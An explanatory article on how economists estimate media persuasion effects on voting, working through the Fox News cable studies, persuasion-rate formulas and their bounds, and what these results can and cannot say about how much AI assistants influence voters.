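# Using media effects on votes as a baseline for political persuasion by AI assistants

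## What a media persuasion estimate measures

Research on media persuasion measures how far the things people watch, read and hear change the way they vote. Much of it relies on accidents of access: a cable company adds a news channel in one town and not in the next, and economists or political scientists compare how the two towns vote. AI assistants, the general-purpose chatbots that people use for information and everyday tasks, raise the same question about votes, and the older results are the obvious yardstick. It is an easy yardstick to misread. The best-known study, of Fox News's arrival on American cable, contains an effect of 0.7 percentage points and an effect of 28 percent, and both describe the same votes. (A percentage point is the unit for a change in a share. A party that goes from 50 to 51 percent has gained one.)

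### Why viewers and non-viewers are a bad comparison

The simplest method is to ask people what they watch and what they believe. DellaVigna and Kaplan, in *The Political Impact of Media Bias*, discuss a 2003 survey in which 33 percent of Fox News viewers wrongly believed that weapons of mass destruction had been found in Iraq, compared with 22 percent of all respondents. If the channel caused the whole gap, it persuaded 14 percent of the viewers who would not otherwise have held that belief. But people on the right tend to choose right-leaning channels, and many of these viewers might have believed the same thing without watching Fox News.

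Adjusting for party helps less than one would hope. In audience data from 2000 and 2001, 37.5 percent of Fox News viewers called themselves Republicans, compared with 26.2 percent of everyone else. DellaVigna and Kaplan point out in *The Fox News Effect* that the interviews took place after the channel arrived, so the gap could reflect Republicans choosing Fox, Fox persuading viewers to become Republicans, or both.

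Researchers can break the link by deciding who sees what. In a laboratory, they can show political advertisements to a random half of their subjects, but they usually ask only minutes later, in an unfamiliar setting, how the subjects intend to vote. They can also give away newspaper subscriptions at random before a real election. One team did this in Virginia in 2005, but had to rely on the self-reported votes of 1,011 people in a single county. In a natural experiment, circumstances outside the researcher's control expose some people and not others in a way close to random. The researcher is less certain that exposure was random, but can measure actual votes, often millions of them.

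### Two towns

Alder and Birch are two invented towns in the same county, each with 10,000 adults. Before an election, Alder's cable company adds a news channel with a slant toward the Orange party, meaning that it consistently favors the party in what it says or leaves out. Birch's company does not add the channel. On election day, 4,120 adults in Alder and 4,000 in Birch vote Orange.

That difference, 41.2 percent of adults against 40 percent, is the **availability effect**. It compares outcomes in places that could receive a source with outcomes in places that could not, whether or not anybody used it. **Exposure** is actual use, measured either as a share of people or in minutes, and a figure for it is hard to interpret without knowing which. Suppose a survey finds that 25 percent of adults in Alder watched the channel in the past week, compared with 5 percent in Birch, where a few households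 have satellite dishes. The difference in exposure is 20 percentage points.

The cable company's choice works here as an **instrument**, something that changes exposure but affects votes in no other way. Researchers cannot fully verify from the data that the choice had no other effect on votes. Cable systems in the 1990s had limited capacity, so a company sometimes had to drop one channel to carry another. If Alder lost a rival news channel in the same week, the 1.2 points combine the effect of gaining one channel with the effect of losing the other.

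**Compliers** are the people whose exposure changes because of the instrument. In Alder, they are the 2,000 adults who watch only because the channel is on cable. Another 500 would watch by satellite anyway (always-takers), and 7,500 would not watch even with the channel on cable (never-takers). An estimate from this design applies only to the 2,000 compliers.

Comparing two towns can't isolate the channel's effect, since Alder might differ from Birch in many other ways. With thousands of towns, a researcher can add **fixed effects**, controls that confine a comparison to units in the same area or period, so that each town with the channel is compared with nearby towns. These controls can determine whether the comparison is valid. Towns that carried Fox News by 2000 had already voted more Republican in 1996, but DellaVigna and Kaplan found no sign of that difference once they compared towns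 within the same county or congressional district and controlled for the size of the cable system. A **placebo test** checks that the estimated effect is absent where the channel could not have caused it, such as before its launch. If towns like Alder were already moving toward Orange by then, something else was causing the shift.

### The persuasion rate

A TV channel that shifts a town's vote by 1.2 points may be weakly persuasive, or it may be highly persuasive but seen by few people. The **persuasion rate** distinguishes between these cases. It is the share of people the source wins over, among those who were exposed to it and did not already support the side it promotes.

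The formula that most researchers use appears in a survey of the field by DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010), in *Persuasion*. Let *y* be the share of adults who would vote Orange if the channel did not exist, *e* the share of a town that watches, and *f* the persuasion rate. The Orange share in either town is then

*y* + *e* × *f* × (1 − *y*)

which is the people who would have voted Orange anyway plus the watchers whom the channel converts. Subtract Birch's share from Alder's. The first *y* cancels, and what remains is the difference in exposure times *f* times (1 − *y*). Rearranging gives

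*f* = difference in outcome ÷ (difference in exposure × share not already persuaded)

For the two towns, that is 0.012 ÷ (0.20 × 0.60), or 10 percent. The cable company's decision created 2,000 extra viewers. About 1,200 of them were not already Orange voters, and 120 of those, again 10 percent, changed their vote.

This calculation uses Birch's 40 percent to approximate *y*, which nobody observes because Birch has satellite viewers. Solving the two equations exactly gives 39.7 percent for *y* and 9.95 percent for the rate. The approximation causes little error as long as few people in the comparison group are exposed or the effect is small.

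The division can turn a small effect into a high persuasion rate. DellaVigna and Gentzkow give the example of a campaign mailer that raises turnout by one percentage point. If only 10 percent of the target group received it, and 80 percent would have voted regardless, the mailer persuaded half of the recipients who would not otherwise have voted. DellaVigna and Gentzkow also warn against treating the rate as a constant, because it varies with the quality of the message, the audience's prior beliefs and who is in the audience.

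The people "not already persuaded" are those who would have voted for the other side or stayed home. Suppose 40 percent of Birch's adults vote Orange, 40 percent vote for the rival party and 20 percent do not vote. If Alder's extra 120 Orange votes all came from the rival, Orange's share of votes cast rises from 50 to 51.5 percent. If they all came from non-voters, it rises to about 50.7 percent. The channel wins over the same number of people in both cases, but the vote share moves about half as much in the second, which is why DellaVigna and Kaplan add a turnout correction to the formula. A reader who applies the basic formula to a shift in the share of votes cast can be off by a factor of two.

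### What counts as watching

The 25 percent who watched in Alder were people who said they had seen the channel at some point in the past week. Suppose the survey had instead used diaries and counted only people who watched for at least half an hour at a stretch. Exposure might fall to 6 percent in Alder and 1 percent in Birch. The votes would be the same, but the persuasion rate would be 0.012 ÷ (0.05 × 0.60), or 40 percent.

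The same pattern appears in real data. DellaVigna and Kaplan report that Fox News convinced 3 to 8 percent of its non-Republican audience to vote Republican under a loose measure of audience, and 11 to 28 percent under a strict one.

Neither definition is wrong, but they bias the persuasion rate in opposite directions. The loose one lowers the rate by including people who barely noticed the channel in the denominator. The strict one raises it by leaving casual viewers out of the denominator while keeping any votes they changed in the numerator, which credits heavy viewers with those votes. The availability effect is the same under either definition because it uses no exposure data. The exposure measure can matter more to a persuasion rate than the choice of study, so a rate quoted without it is incomplete.

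### Whose persuasion rate it is

The derivation above assumed that the channel moves nobody away from Orange, that the survey measured exposure correctly, and that viewers are no different from non-viewers. *Identifying the effect of persuasion* (Jun and Lee, 2022) shows what a researcher can still learn without such assumptions. It defines the persuasion rate as the probability that someone who would not take the action without the message would take it with the message. No one can observe the same person both with and without the message, so researchers have to infer the rate.

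Begin with backlash. Some viewers may dislike the channel enough to vote against whatever it favors. Suppose the 2,000 compliers resemble the town, so that 800 would have voted Orange without the channel and 920 do with it. Perhaps the channel won 120 and lost none. Perhaps it won 400 and lost 280, or, at the extreme, won 920 and lost all 800 of its original supporters. The net figure is identical, while the share of persuadable viewers whom it won runs from 10 to 77 percent. What survives is the bottom of the range. If backlash is possible, the usual calculation gives a floor. (For the whole town the floor needs one more condition, that the channel would not on average repel the people whose viewing the cable company did not change.)

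The assumption that viewers are like everyone else distorts the estimate more. The 120 votes came from compliers, but the formula scales them by the 60 percent of the whole town that was not already Orange. If 70 percent of compliers were already Orange, only 600 were open to persuasion, and the rate among them is 20 percent. If only 20 percent were already Orange, the rate is 7.5 percent. Neither figure describes the 7,500 people who would not have watched. Jun and Lee conclude that the standard measure does not generally give the true rate for any group, and they object to calling it a persuasion rate. It is correct if everyone is a complier, or if exposure is as good as random.

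How much a researcher can recover depends on the data. With backlash ruled out, their results for Alder and Birch look like this:

| What the researcher has | Rate among compliers | Rate among all adults |
|---|---|---|
| Votes by town | 2 to 100 percent | 2 to 100 percent |
| Votes by town, and a separate survey of viewing | 6 to 100 percent | 2 to 100 percent |
| Votes and viewing for the same individuals | An exact figure | 2 percent up to a ceiling that may be below 100 |

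The low end for compliers is 6 percent, based on 120 conversions among 2,000 people and the assumption that none of them would otherwise have voted Orange. The low end for the whole town is 2 percent, which assumes the channel could have persuaded only those 120 of the 6,000 adults who were not Orange voters. The high ends are so high because nobody knows how the channel would have affected people who never saw it.

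If partisans are especially likely to watch Fox News, the familiar 10 percent estimate understates the effect on viewers who were open to persuasion, a bias that DellaVigna and Kaplan acknowledge. The estimate may also greatly overstate the effect on the public at large. Jun and Lee reanalyzed the Fox News data and found that the persuasion rate for all adults could lie anywhere from about 1 percent or less to 99.7 percent. For compliers, the people who watch the channel if it is available to them and not otherwise, the rate was at least 12 or at least 38 percent, depending on the fixed effects used.

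The standard formula sometimes gives a persuasion rate above 100 percent, which is impossible for a share of people. In an experiment that gave Chinese students access to the uncensored internet, the median rate across 11 outcomes is 101 percent. Jun and Lee got 110 percent for *The Washington Post* when they applied the formula to the Virginia newspaper experiment. The free subscription had raised regular newspaper reading by only about six percentage points, so the formula divided a modest difference in votes by a very small difference in exposure. Their own estimate for compliers is 81 percent, with an 80 percent confidence interval from 12 to 100, and for the whole group they can say only that the rate lies between 7 and 63 percent.

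These results are less helpful when exposure is mismeasured, because those that use exposure data assume it is correct. The 2 percent lower bound requires only data on votes and availability, so errors in the survey's count of viewers don't affect it.

What a persuasion rate measures also depends on its denominator. Jun and Lee (2024), in *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences*, study designs that compare changes over time between places that received a message and places that did not, and they distinguish a forward rate from a backward one. The forward rate, used so far, is the share of people the channel won over among those who would not have voted Orange without it. The backward rate is the share of exposed Orange voters who would not have voted Orange without the channel. Among Alder's compliers, if they resemble the town, the forward rate is 120 out of 1,200,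 or 10 percent, and the backward rate is 120 out of 920, or 13 percent. The forward rate is the one a campaign manager needs when buying airtime, while the backward rate shows how much of a party's support it owes to a channel.

### Two questions about AI

The question "Do AI assistants sway voters?" combines two questions that need different evidence. The first is how much a chatbot can influence voters when its operator has told it to move them toward a candidate or position. The second is how much ordinary use influences voters, when people use an assistant for their own purposes and know of no instruction to persuade.

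Researchers can answer much of the first question with an experiment. They assign conversations with a chatbot at random and instruct the chatbot which side to promote. If everyone assigned to a conversation takes part, every participant is a complier, and the basic formula is easy to apply. Such an experiment doesn't measure how many voters would have this kind of conversation in an actual election.

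In ordinary use, people choose whether to use an assistant, which one, and what to ask it, so the self-selection problem with Fox News viewers returns. Where everyone has access, there is also no town without it, like Birch, to use as a comparison. A persuasion rate also requires a promoted side, and the direction of an assistant's influence is uncertain. It is fairly safe to assume that a partisan channel moves few viewers the other way, but an assistant might nudge one user toward Orange and the next user away. The average effect could then be close to zero even though many votes changed.

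Media estimates match neither question exactly. They measure the effect of sources with a steady slant, as in the persuasion experiments, but on an audience that chose to watch, as in ordinary use. An experiment that assigns people to talk politics with a chatbot also reaches people who would never have started such a conversation. The votes in Alder provide no information about their counterparts, the 7,500 who would not have watched.

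## Estimating the effect of a new channel: Fox News and the 2000 election

Rupert Murdoch's company launched the Fox News Channel in October 1996, a month before that year's presidential election. Four years later, about a fifth of the American towns in a large sample appeared to have it on cable. DellaVigna and Kaplan compared how those towns and their neighbors voted in 2000, when George W. Bush narrowly beat Al Gore. Their study is worth following step by step, partly because it ran into many of the problems this design can have. An early draft found no effect, and the directory they used to identify towns with Fox turned out to be badly out of date.

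### How some towns got Fox and others did not

Laying cables was so expensive that only 10 percent of the towns had two or more cable companies. Each cable system had room for a limited number of channels, so Fox offered companies a one-time payment of $10 per subscriber to carry it, according to the 2006 working paper version of DellaVigna and Kaplan's study. Fox reached agreements with the large operators at different times, so a town's access depended partly on which company owned its cables. TCI signed early, and by November 2000 its successor carried Fox in 32.5 percent of the towns it served, compared with 7.5 percent for Adelphia, which signed late.

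The design also needs a channel that differs from what viewers already had. One measure of slant compares the think tanks that a news program cites with those that members of Congress cite. On this scale, where higher scores are more liberal, Fox's *Special Report* scored 39.7 and the average elected official 50.1. Programs on CNN and the three big networks scored between 56.0 and 73.7.

DellaVigna and Kaplan took each town's channel list from the 2001 edition of the *Television and Cable Factbook*, a trade directory. Votes were harder to link to towns. Seventeen states gave results by town, or by precinct with the town named. Another 11 gave only precinct names, such as "Hot Springs Retirement Hm", so they wrote a program that removed numbers and common words to recover the town's name. Matching votes, cable listings and census data across these 28 states gave them 10,126 towns. They dropped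 289 where some cable systems carried Fox and others did not, 324 whose systems lacked even CNN, and 257 with suspicious vote counts, which left 9,256.

### From a negative estimate to a positive one

The outcome is the change from 1996 to 2000 in the Republican share of the two-party vote. A plain average is discouraging. Towns with Fox moved 5.9 percentage points toward the Republicans, and towns without it moved 7.1. Weighting each town by the number of votes cast, so that the result describes the average voter and not the average town, shrinks the gap to -0.25 points, with a standard error of 0.37. (The standard error measures the uncertainty in an estimate. The true value usually lies within two standard errors of it.)

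A simple comparison of towns with and without Fox is biased because Fox got onto large cable systems first, and those systems served more urban places, where Bush gained less than in small rural towns. DellaVigna and Kaplan therefore added controls in stages. With 24 census measures, such as education, race, income and their changes since 1990, the estimated effect is 0.27 percentage points. Controlling for the number of channels and potential subscribers raises it to 0.80. Adding fixed effects gives the two headline estimates, 0.42 points (standard error 0.15) within congressional districts and 0.69 points (0.14) within counties.

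The effect appears only after adding controls, which is a reason to be suspicious of it. The main defense is a test of whether earlier voting predicts access to Fox. With only the census controls, a town that was 10 points more Republican in 1996 was 6.4 points more likely to have Fox. Controls for the cable system cut that difference to 3.9 points, and within districts the difference is -0.3 points, with a standard error of 0.9. Within districts, the census measures no longer predict access, and neither does the change in a town's vote between 1988 and 1992, though DellaVigna and Kaplan could find the 1992 results for only 3,722 towns.

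With district or county fixed effects, the estimate uses only districts or counties where some towns had Fox and others did not. The district figure comes from 7,631 towns, and the county figure comes from 3,890 towns in 284 of the sample's 1,156 counties. The county comparison matches towns more closely but represents less of the country.

### Checks on years when Fox could not matter

DellaVigna and Kaplan ran placebo tests in both directions. By 2003 Fox had reached 4,844 of 8,645 towns. If it had spread to places that were already turning Republican, the towns that received it after 2000 should have shifted toward Republicans between 1996 and 2000. The estimated shift in those towns is -0.01 points (0.12).

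The other tests use elections from before Fox existed. Within districts, having Fox in 2000 is associated with a change of -0.24 points (standard error 0.31) between 1992 and 1996, and 0.26 points (0.26) between 1988 and 1992. Neither differs reliably from zero, but the standard errors are large relative to an effect of 0.42, so these tests would miss a trend big enough to account for much of that effect. Another limitation is that the published versions use only within-district comparisons.

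### Other races, turnout and competing channels

DellaVigna and Kaplan find that Fox also raised the Republican share by about 0.7 points in Senate races outside New York, which it rarely covered. The effect in New York was not reliably different. In the two months before the election, Fox's two leading talk shows mentioned the New York candidates, Hillary Clinton and Rick Lazio, 99 times and all other Senate candidates combined 73 times. Many of those 73 mentions were of Joe Lieberman, who was also running for vice president. DellaVigna and Kaplan conclude that the channel shifted viewers' general politics and not just their opinion of a candidate. The evidence is weaker than for the presidential race, because in the working paper the Senate effect loses statistical significance when they keep only the 4,177 towns where the Fox and non-Fox groups are most alike.

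The effect on turnout is even less certain. Fox's arrival is associated with a statistically significant 1.8 percent increase in votes cast in the county comparison, but the increase in the district comparison is only 0.5 percent, which is within the margin of error. The increase appears mainly in Democratic districts, where the effect on vote share also tends to be larger. DellaVigna and Kaplan interpret this as a sign that Fox brought conservative nonvoters to the polls.

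Competition seems to have weakened the effect. Ten more cable channels reduce it by 0.19 points (0.08) in the district comparison and 0.13 (0.08) in the county comparison. For a fully urban town in a Democratic district, the district estimates imply an effect of about 1.0 points with 25 channels and 0.6 with 45. Other news may have offset Fox's slant, or people with more channels may simply have watched less Fox. CNN and the big networks were available in every town in the sample, so the extra channels might not have carried any news.

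### The persuasion rate, with turnout

The outcome here is a share of votes cast, so the persuasion rate needs the turnout correction. Let *r* and *d* be the shares of adults who would vote Republican and Democratic without Fox, with *e* again standing for exposure and *f* for the persuasion rate. The Republican share of the two-party vote is then

(*r* + (1 − *r*) × *e* × *f*) ÷ (*r* + *d* + (1 − *r* − *d*) × *e* × *f*)

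The top counts the original Republicans plus everyone Fox wins over. The bottom counts all voters, including the converts who would not otherwise have voted. Write this out for a town with Fox on cable and a town without it, subtract one from the other, and most terms cancel. Rearranging what is left gives

*f* = (difference in vote share ÷ difference in exposure) × (turnout with Fox × turnout without Fox ÷ *d*)

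Turnout was about 56.0 percent of adults in both groups, and Gore won 54.7 percent of the two-party vote in the weighted sample. So *d* is 0.560 × 0.547 = 0.306, and the last bracket is 1.024. Without the turnout correction, the multiplier would be 1 ÷ (1 − *r*) = 1.34, so the correction lowers the persuasion rate by about a quarter.

The difference in exposure comes from viewing diaries kept by 11,388 people in 568 towns around Chicago, Los Angeles, New York, Pittsburgh and Washington. Having Fox on cable raised the share who watched at least one full half hour in a week by 3.71 points within districts and 2.51 within counties. For most of these people, DellaVigna and Kaplan lacked the looser measure, which relies on recall. They estimated it from CNN, whose audience was 3.43 times as large on the loose measure as on the strict one. That gives differences of 12.71 and 8.60 points, and these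 persuasion rates:

- Within districts: 1.024 × 0.0042 ÷ 0.1271 = 3.4 percent
- Within counties: 1.024 × 0.0069 ÷ 0.0860 = 8.3 percent (8.2 if one starts from these rounded figures)

The strict measure gives 11.6 and 28.3 percent. All four estimates are imprecise. The 28.3 percent estimate has a standard error of 10.2 points, so its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 8 to 48 percent.

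Fox's own audience was 4.7 times as large on the loose measure, and using that ratio instead of CNN's would lower the first two rates to about 2.4 and 6.0 percent. The assumption that Fox converts Democrats and nonvoters at the same rate would instead make the estimates too low if Fox was better at mobilizing nonvoters. Under that assumption, the county rate of 8.3 percent implies about 0.6 percent more votes cast, a third of the increase that DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate directly.

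### Did Fox decide the election?

To get a national total, DellaVigna and Kaplan take the midpoint of their two estimates, 0.55 points, and multiply by the 34 percent of the population whose cable systems carried Fox. The result is 0.19 points of the national vote, or about 200,000 votes moved from Gore to Bush.

For Florida, which decided the election, "The Fox News Effect: Media Bias and Voting" multiplies the share of residents with access to Fox News (0.328) by the estimated effect of access on the Republican vote share (0.0055) and the number of votes cast (5,963,110). The result is 10,757 votes, compared with Bush's official margin of 537.

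The comparison is weaker than it sounds. The margin was so small that an effect of only 0.03 points in towns with Fox would have been enough, so the conclusion depends much more on whether the effect in Florida was positive than on the size of the national estimate. Florida is not one of the 28 states in the sample. In the working paper, DellaVigna and Kaplan note that using their estimate for Southern states would make the Florida figure smaller and possibly negative. They also warn against relying on the Southern estimate, because the sample has only 725 Southern towns, all in safely Republican states.

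### The draft that found no effect

In August 2005 the economist Alan Krueger reported in *The New York Times* that a study had found Fox News made no difference to voting. He was describing an early draft of this study. DellaVigna and Kaplan later made three changes, and in the published article they undo them one after another to show how the result changes. Each row below keeps the alterations in the rows above it. The figures are percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

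| Version | Within districts | Within counties |
|---|---|---|
| Published estimate | 0.42 (0.15) | 0.69 (0.14) |
| Count every town equally, whatever its size | 0.14 (0.16) | 0.40 (0.15) |
| Put back 546 towns with partial Fox access or doubtful vote counts | 0.02 (0.15) | 0.22 (0.14) |
| Leave out Hawaii, New Jersey, North Dakota and Wyoming | -0.03 (0.16) | 0.17 (0.14) |

The last row essentially corresponds to the analysis in the original draft. Adding the four states made little difference, and DellaVigna and Kaplan had left them out only because they did not yet have the data.

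The other two changes are easy to defend. An estimate of how many votes Fox moved should give a city more weight than a village, and counting a town as having Fox when only part of it did blurs the comparison. Still, they made these choices after a first analysis had found no effect, and undoing the weighting alone takes the district estimate from clearly positive to indistinguishable from zero.

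When they count towns equally but keep only those with at least 2,000 voters, the district estimate is 0.41 points (0.17). This supports their case because it suggests the effect does not depend on the heavy weight given to a few big cities. The effect fades when thousands of very small towns dominate the sample, either because Fox mattered less there or because the data are worse.

### Towns on the wrong list

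A more serious problem with the original study's access data emerged a decade later. Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, use a different design based on a channel's position in the cable lineup, but in an appendix they check the original data against records from Nielsen, the audience-measurement company. The *Factbook* had updated only 22 percent of its entries between 1999 and 2000, while Fox was spreading quickly, whereas Nielsen updated nearly all of its entries every year.

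Where the sources disagreed, Martin and Yurukoglu looked for channel guides in local newspapers. They could settle 45 cases, and Nielsen was right in 42 of them. For instance, the *Factbook* listed no Fox News in Minneapolis in November 2000, but the *Star Tribune* had listed it on channel 21B in October.

Martin and Yurukoglu conclude that nearly 40 percent of the towns DellaVigna and Kaplan classified as having no Fox actually had it, though the town counts they print are slightly inconsistent and imply a figure above 45 percent. There was a sign of this error in the original study, where about half of Fox's audience seemed to be watching without cable. DellaVigna and Kaplan attributed this to satellite dishes or errors in the access data. Martin and Yurukoglu point out that the satellite explanation would require about three quarters of satellite subscribers to be Fox viewers, compared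 with 19 percent in their own survey data.

They then reran both main comparisons on the 8,013 towns they could match to Nielsen's records:

| | Within districts | Within counties |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on 1996–2000 change, *Factbook* access | 0.52 (0.17) | 0.78 (0.17) |
| Effect on 1996–2000 change, Nielsen access | 0.36 (0.12) | 0.26 (0.14) |
| Placebo: 1992–1996 change, *Factbook* access | -0.39 (0.34) | -1.11 (0.29) |
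| Placebo: 1992–1996 change, Nielsen access | 0.28 (0.21) | 0.05 (0.24) |

The corrected estimates range from 0.26 to 0.36 percentage points, while the original estimates ranged from 0.42 to 0.69. Both ranges measure the change in a town's Republican two-party vote share associated with having Fox News on cable, after the same controls. The smaller sample does not explain the drop, because the old access data give higher estimates for those same towns.

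The 2017 paper also simulates how much the *national* Republican share would have fallen if no cable system had carried Fox in 2000. Its estimate, 0.46 points, corresponds to the original study's 0.19, not its 0.42 or 0.69. The estimate changed considerably from an earlier draft, in which Gore would have gained 1.3 percent of the national vote. HuffPost's *No, Fox News Probably Doesn't Change Election Outcomes* disputed the suggestion that this gain could have changed the result.

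### Why better data gave a smaller effect

Correcting the *Factbook*'s data lowered the estimated effect by 30 percent in comparisons within districts and by two thirds in comparisons within counties. This is odd, because mixing up treated and untreated towns normally pulls an estimate toward zero. The "no Fox" group then contains towns that Fox has already affected. With 40 percent or more of that group wrongly labeled, the correction should have nearly doubled the estimate. Unless the drop was due to chance, the *Factbook*'s errors were not random.

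Martin and Yurukoglu suggest one reason: the towns that the directory correctly listed may have carried Fox for longer, and its effect may build up over time. They could not test this because their Nielsen data start in 1998. In their counts, about 77 percent of the towns listed with Fox had it by 1998, compared with roughly 60 percent of the towns that the directory missed. That difference is too small for this explanation to be enough. Even if Fox had changed votes only in towns that had it by 1998, the Nielsen data should still give the larger estimate, according to a simple calculation from these counts.

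DellaVigna and Kaplan had also tested whether longer exposure mattered, using data from 16 states, and found no extra effect in towns that had Fox by 1998. That result is weak evidence if their 1998 access data had the same errors.

The placebo rows suggest a different explanation, that something unrelated to Fox set apart the towns listed as having the channel. With the *Factbook* data, these towns moved 1.1 points away from the Republicans relative to their county neighbors between 1992 and 1996, before the channel could have had any effect. (On the original study's full placebo sample, the figure is 0.7 points, also statistically significant.) With the Nielsen data, that difference disappears. Part of the listed towns' later swing toward the Republicans may therefore have been a return to their usual voting pattern. This is a guess, but it would explain why the county estimate, originally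 the larger of the two, fell more.

The corrected results also have problems. Within districts, the placebo estimate of 0.28 points is nearly as large as the estimated effect of 0.36 points. The county comparison passes its placebo test, but its estimated effect of 0.26 points is less than two standard errors from zero. About 0.3 points is a reasonable summary of the effect of availability, but it is less certain than the original standard errors suggest.

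The correction changes the estimated national total less than the effect per town, because the smaller effect applies to more towns. According to Nielsen, 55 percent of the matched towns had Fox, compared with 19 percent in the *Factbook*. Multiplying 55 percent by the midpoint of the corrected estimates gives 0.17 points, close to the original 0.19. The share of people with access was probably higher than the share of towns, since Fox favored large cable systems.

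The correction's effect on the persuasion rate is less certain, because calculating it also requires a new estimate of how much access raised viewing. Dividing the corrected vote effects by the old differences in exposure gives persuasion rates of about 3 percent on the loose audience measure and 10 percent on the strict one, in both the district and the county comparison. If the old access data also understated the difference in viewing, as one would expect, the true rates are lower. The 8.3 and 28.3 percent figures depend on the county estimate that shrank most after the correction, so they make a poor baseline.

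### Unfamiliar slant or slant that viewers fail to discount

In the working paper, DellaVigna and Kaplan build a small model that gives two reasons why a slanted channel could change votes, even though a viewer who knows that it favors Republicans could allow for the slant.

In the model, a channel reports on one pair of politicians after another. Each report equals the true difference in quality between the Republican and the Democrat, plus a constant slant. Viewers see only the sum, so after a favorable report on Bush they cannot tell how much of the praise reflects Bush and how much reflects Fox, and they attribute some of it to each. As reports accumulate and Fox praises one Republican after another, viewers learn how large the slant is and subtract it. This is the learning explanation. It doesn't require viewers to be irrational, and the effect it describes is temporary.

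The second explanation is that viewers don't fully discount the slant even when they know about it. In the model, a viewer subtracts only a fraction 1 − λ of the slant they perceive, where λ is between 0 and 1. The remaining share, λ, continues to affect their judgment however long they watch.

Suppose viewers start out as unsure about the channel's slant as they are about the politicians. The model's formula then gives the following change in a viewer's opinion for each unit of slant:

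| Pairs of politicians covered | Viewer who discounts fully | Viewer who discounts half (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

The two viewers start fairly close together, so a single early election can't easily distinguish them, but later ones might. DellaVigna and Kaplan find that between 2000 and 2004, towns that had Fox in 2000 moved another 0.21 points toward the Republicans, with a standard error of 0.20. If viewers had learned to discount the slant completely, those towns should have lost the 0.42 points they had gained. In the working paper, they judge that incomplete discounting fits the data best. They also argue that Fox's slant should have been obvious by 2000, in which case learning about it would explain little.

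The 2004 result is weak evidence, though. Many of the comparison towns got Fox between the two elections, so a constant effect would have narrowed the gap. The gap didn't narrow, which is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of either explanation. Fox's audience was also growing, as DellaVigna and Kaplan acknowledge, and more viewing in the early towns could have hidden a decline in the effect on each viewer. And the test uses the same outdated list of towns.

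How widely the 2000 estimate applies depends on which explanation is right. If viewers were still learning about the channel's slant, the estimate measures the channel's effect when its influence on each viewer was near its peak, and it would be a fair baseline only for an AI assistant whose slant users have not yet worked out. If viewers already knew about the slant but failed to discount it, the estimate could also apply to a familiar assistant.

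## Estimating the effect of more viewing: channel position and later elections

Researchers could not keep comparing towns with and without Fox News for long. By 2002 the channel reached the vast majority of cable subscribers, which left too few towns without it for comparison.

Martin and Yurukoglu avoided this problem by studying what happens when people watch a little more. Nearly everyone with cable could watch Fox, but some had it on channel 25 and others on channel 65, and the first group watched more. A viewer whose program has just ended tends to flip through nearby channels and stop when something looks good enough. The most popular channels, such as ESPN and the broadcast networks, mostly have low numbers, so a news channel with a low number gets more of these viewers. Across 34 cable channels, viewing falls in nearly a straight line as the channel number rises.

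Channel position works as an instrument only if cable companies did not give Fox better channel numbers in places where people were already likely to like it. The history of cable makes this more plausible. Fox and MSNBC arrived in the mid-1990s, when cable systems were switching from analog to digital equipment and adding many channels. New channels often got the next free number, so Fox's position depended on when a system finished its negotiations and when it upgraded. Companies then avoided changing the numbers because that would have confused customers, though some local managers did later move channels to group similar ones together.

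### From channel number to votes

The first stage estimates how much the channel number changes viewing. Martin and Yurukoglu used Nielsen's viewing figures by zip code for 2005 to 2008 and compared zip codes in the same state and year. They controlled for many local characteristics, including income, religion, and Republican votes and donations in 1996. Moving Fox one place lower, say from channel 41 to channel 40, adds 0.174 minutes to average weekly viewing. The standard deviation of Fox's channel position is about 17 places. They report that lowering the position by one standard deviation adds about 2.5 minutes a week, although 17 times 0.174 is nearly 3.

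The second stage relates this predicted viewing to each zip code's vote in 2008, when John McCain was the Republican candidate. The table shows the results of both stages, with standard errors in brackets for the first and 95 percent confidence intervals for the second.

| | Within states | Within counties |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes of weekly viewing added by moving Fox one place lower | 0.174 (0.028) | 0.097 (0.033) |
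| Strength of the instrument (F-statistic) | 39.0 | 8.9 |
| Points added to the Republican share by one more minute a week | 0.152 (0.056 to 0.277) | 0.157 (-0.126 to 0.938) |
| The same, controlling for Fox viewing by local satellite subscribers | 0.120 (0.005 to 0.248) | 0.098 (-0.121 to 0.429) |

In the headline result, watching Fox for 2.5 more minutes a week raises the Republican share by 0.3 points among compliers, here the people who watch more Fox when its channel number is lower. That matches the more cautious estimate in the bottom row (2.5 × 0.12), while the row above it would give nearly 0.4 points. For an extra hour a week, the cautious estimate comes to 7.2 points.

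The 2.5 extra minutes are an average over a population in which most people watch no cable news at all, so the increase need not be spread evenly across the town. If one person in 24 watched an extra hour and 7.2 percent of those people changed their vote, the average increase would still be 2.5 minutes and about one voter in 300 would still change sides.

Channel numbers barely change from year to year, so people with Fox on a low channel had usually been watching slightly more of it for years. Over a four-year election cycle, an extra 2.5 minutes a week adds up to almost nine hours. If votes respond to all of that viewing, dividing the effect by one week's minutes overstates the effect of each minute.

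The within-county estimates in the right-hand column are the weak point. The estimated effect per minute is similar, but both intervals include zero. Channel numbers vary less within a county, and a common rule of thumb treats an F-statistic below 10 as a sign of a weak instrument. Survey data on individuals don't strengthen the result. In the appendix, Martin and Yurukoglu report that channel position has no detectable effect on individuals' viewing within counties, and that even within states the interval for the effect on voting intentions includes zero.

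### Could the channel number reflect local politics?

If cable companies had placed Fox according to local taste, its channel position should correlate with local politics from before Fox existed. Martin and Yurukoglu find no reliable relationship between Fox's channel number and Republican votes or campaign donations in 1996.

The most persuasive check uses satellite subscribers, who live in the same zip codes but see a national channel list. If cable systems gave Fox low channel numbers where people wanted to watch it, satellite subscribers there should watch more of it too. Within states, moving Fox one channel lower on cable adds 0.264 minutes of viewing a week among cable subscribers and 0.050 among satellite subscribers, though the satellite figure is not reliably different from zero. Within counties, the satellite figure has the opposite sign. Fox's position on neighboring cable systems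 doesn't predict local viewing or votes either.

In another check, places whose demographics predict more Fox viewing tended to have Fox on slightly higher channels, and within states this relationship is statistically significant. Martin and Yurukoglu find this reassuring because it would hide an effect of Fox rather than create one, but it also shows that the channel numbers were not quite random. Without controls for demographics, Fox's position has no detectable relationship with the 2008 vote. The result therefore depends on those controls, as the estimate from the entry of Fox did. It also assumes that unmeasured local tastes are not related to position in a way that would exaggerate the effect.

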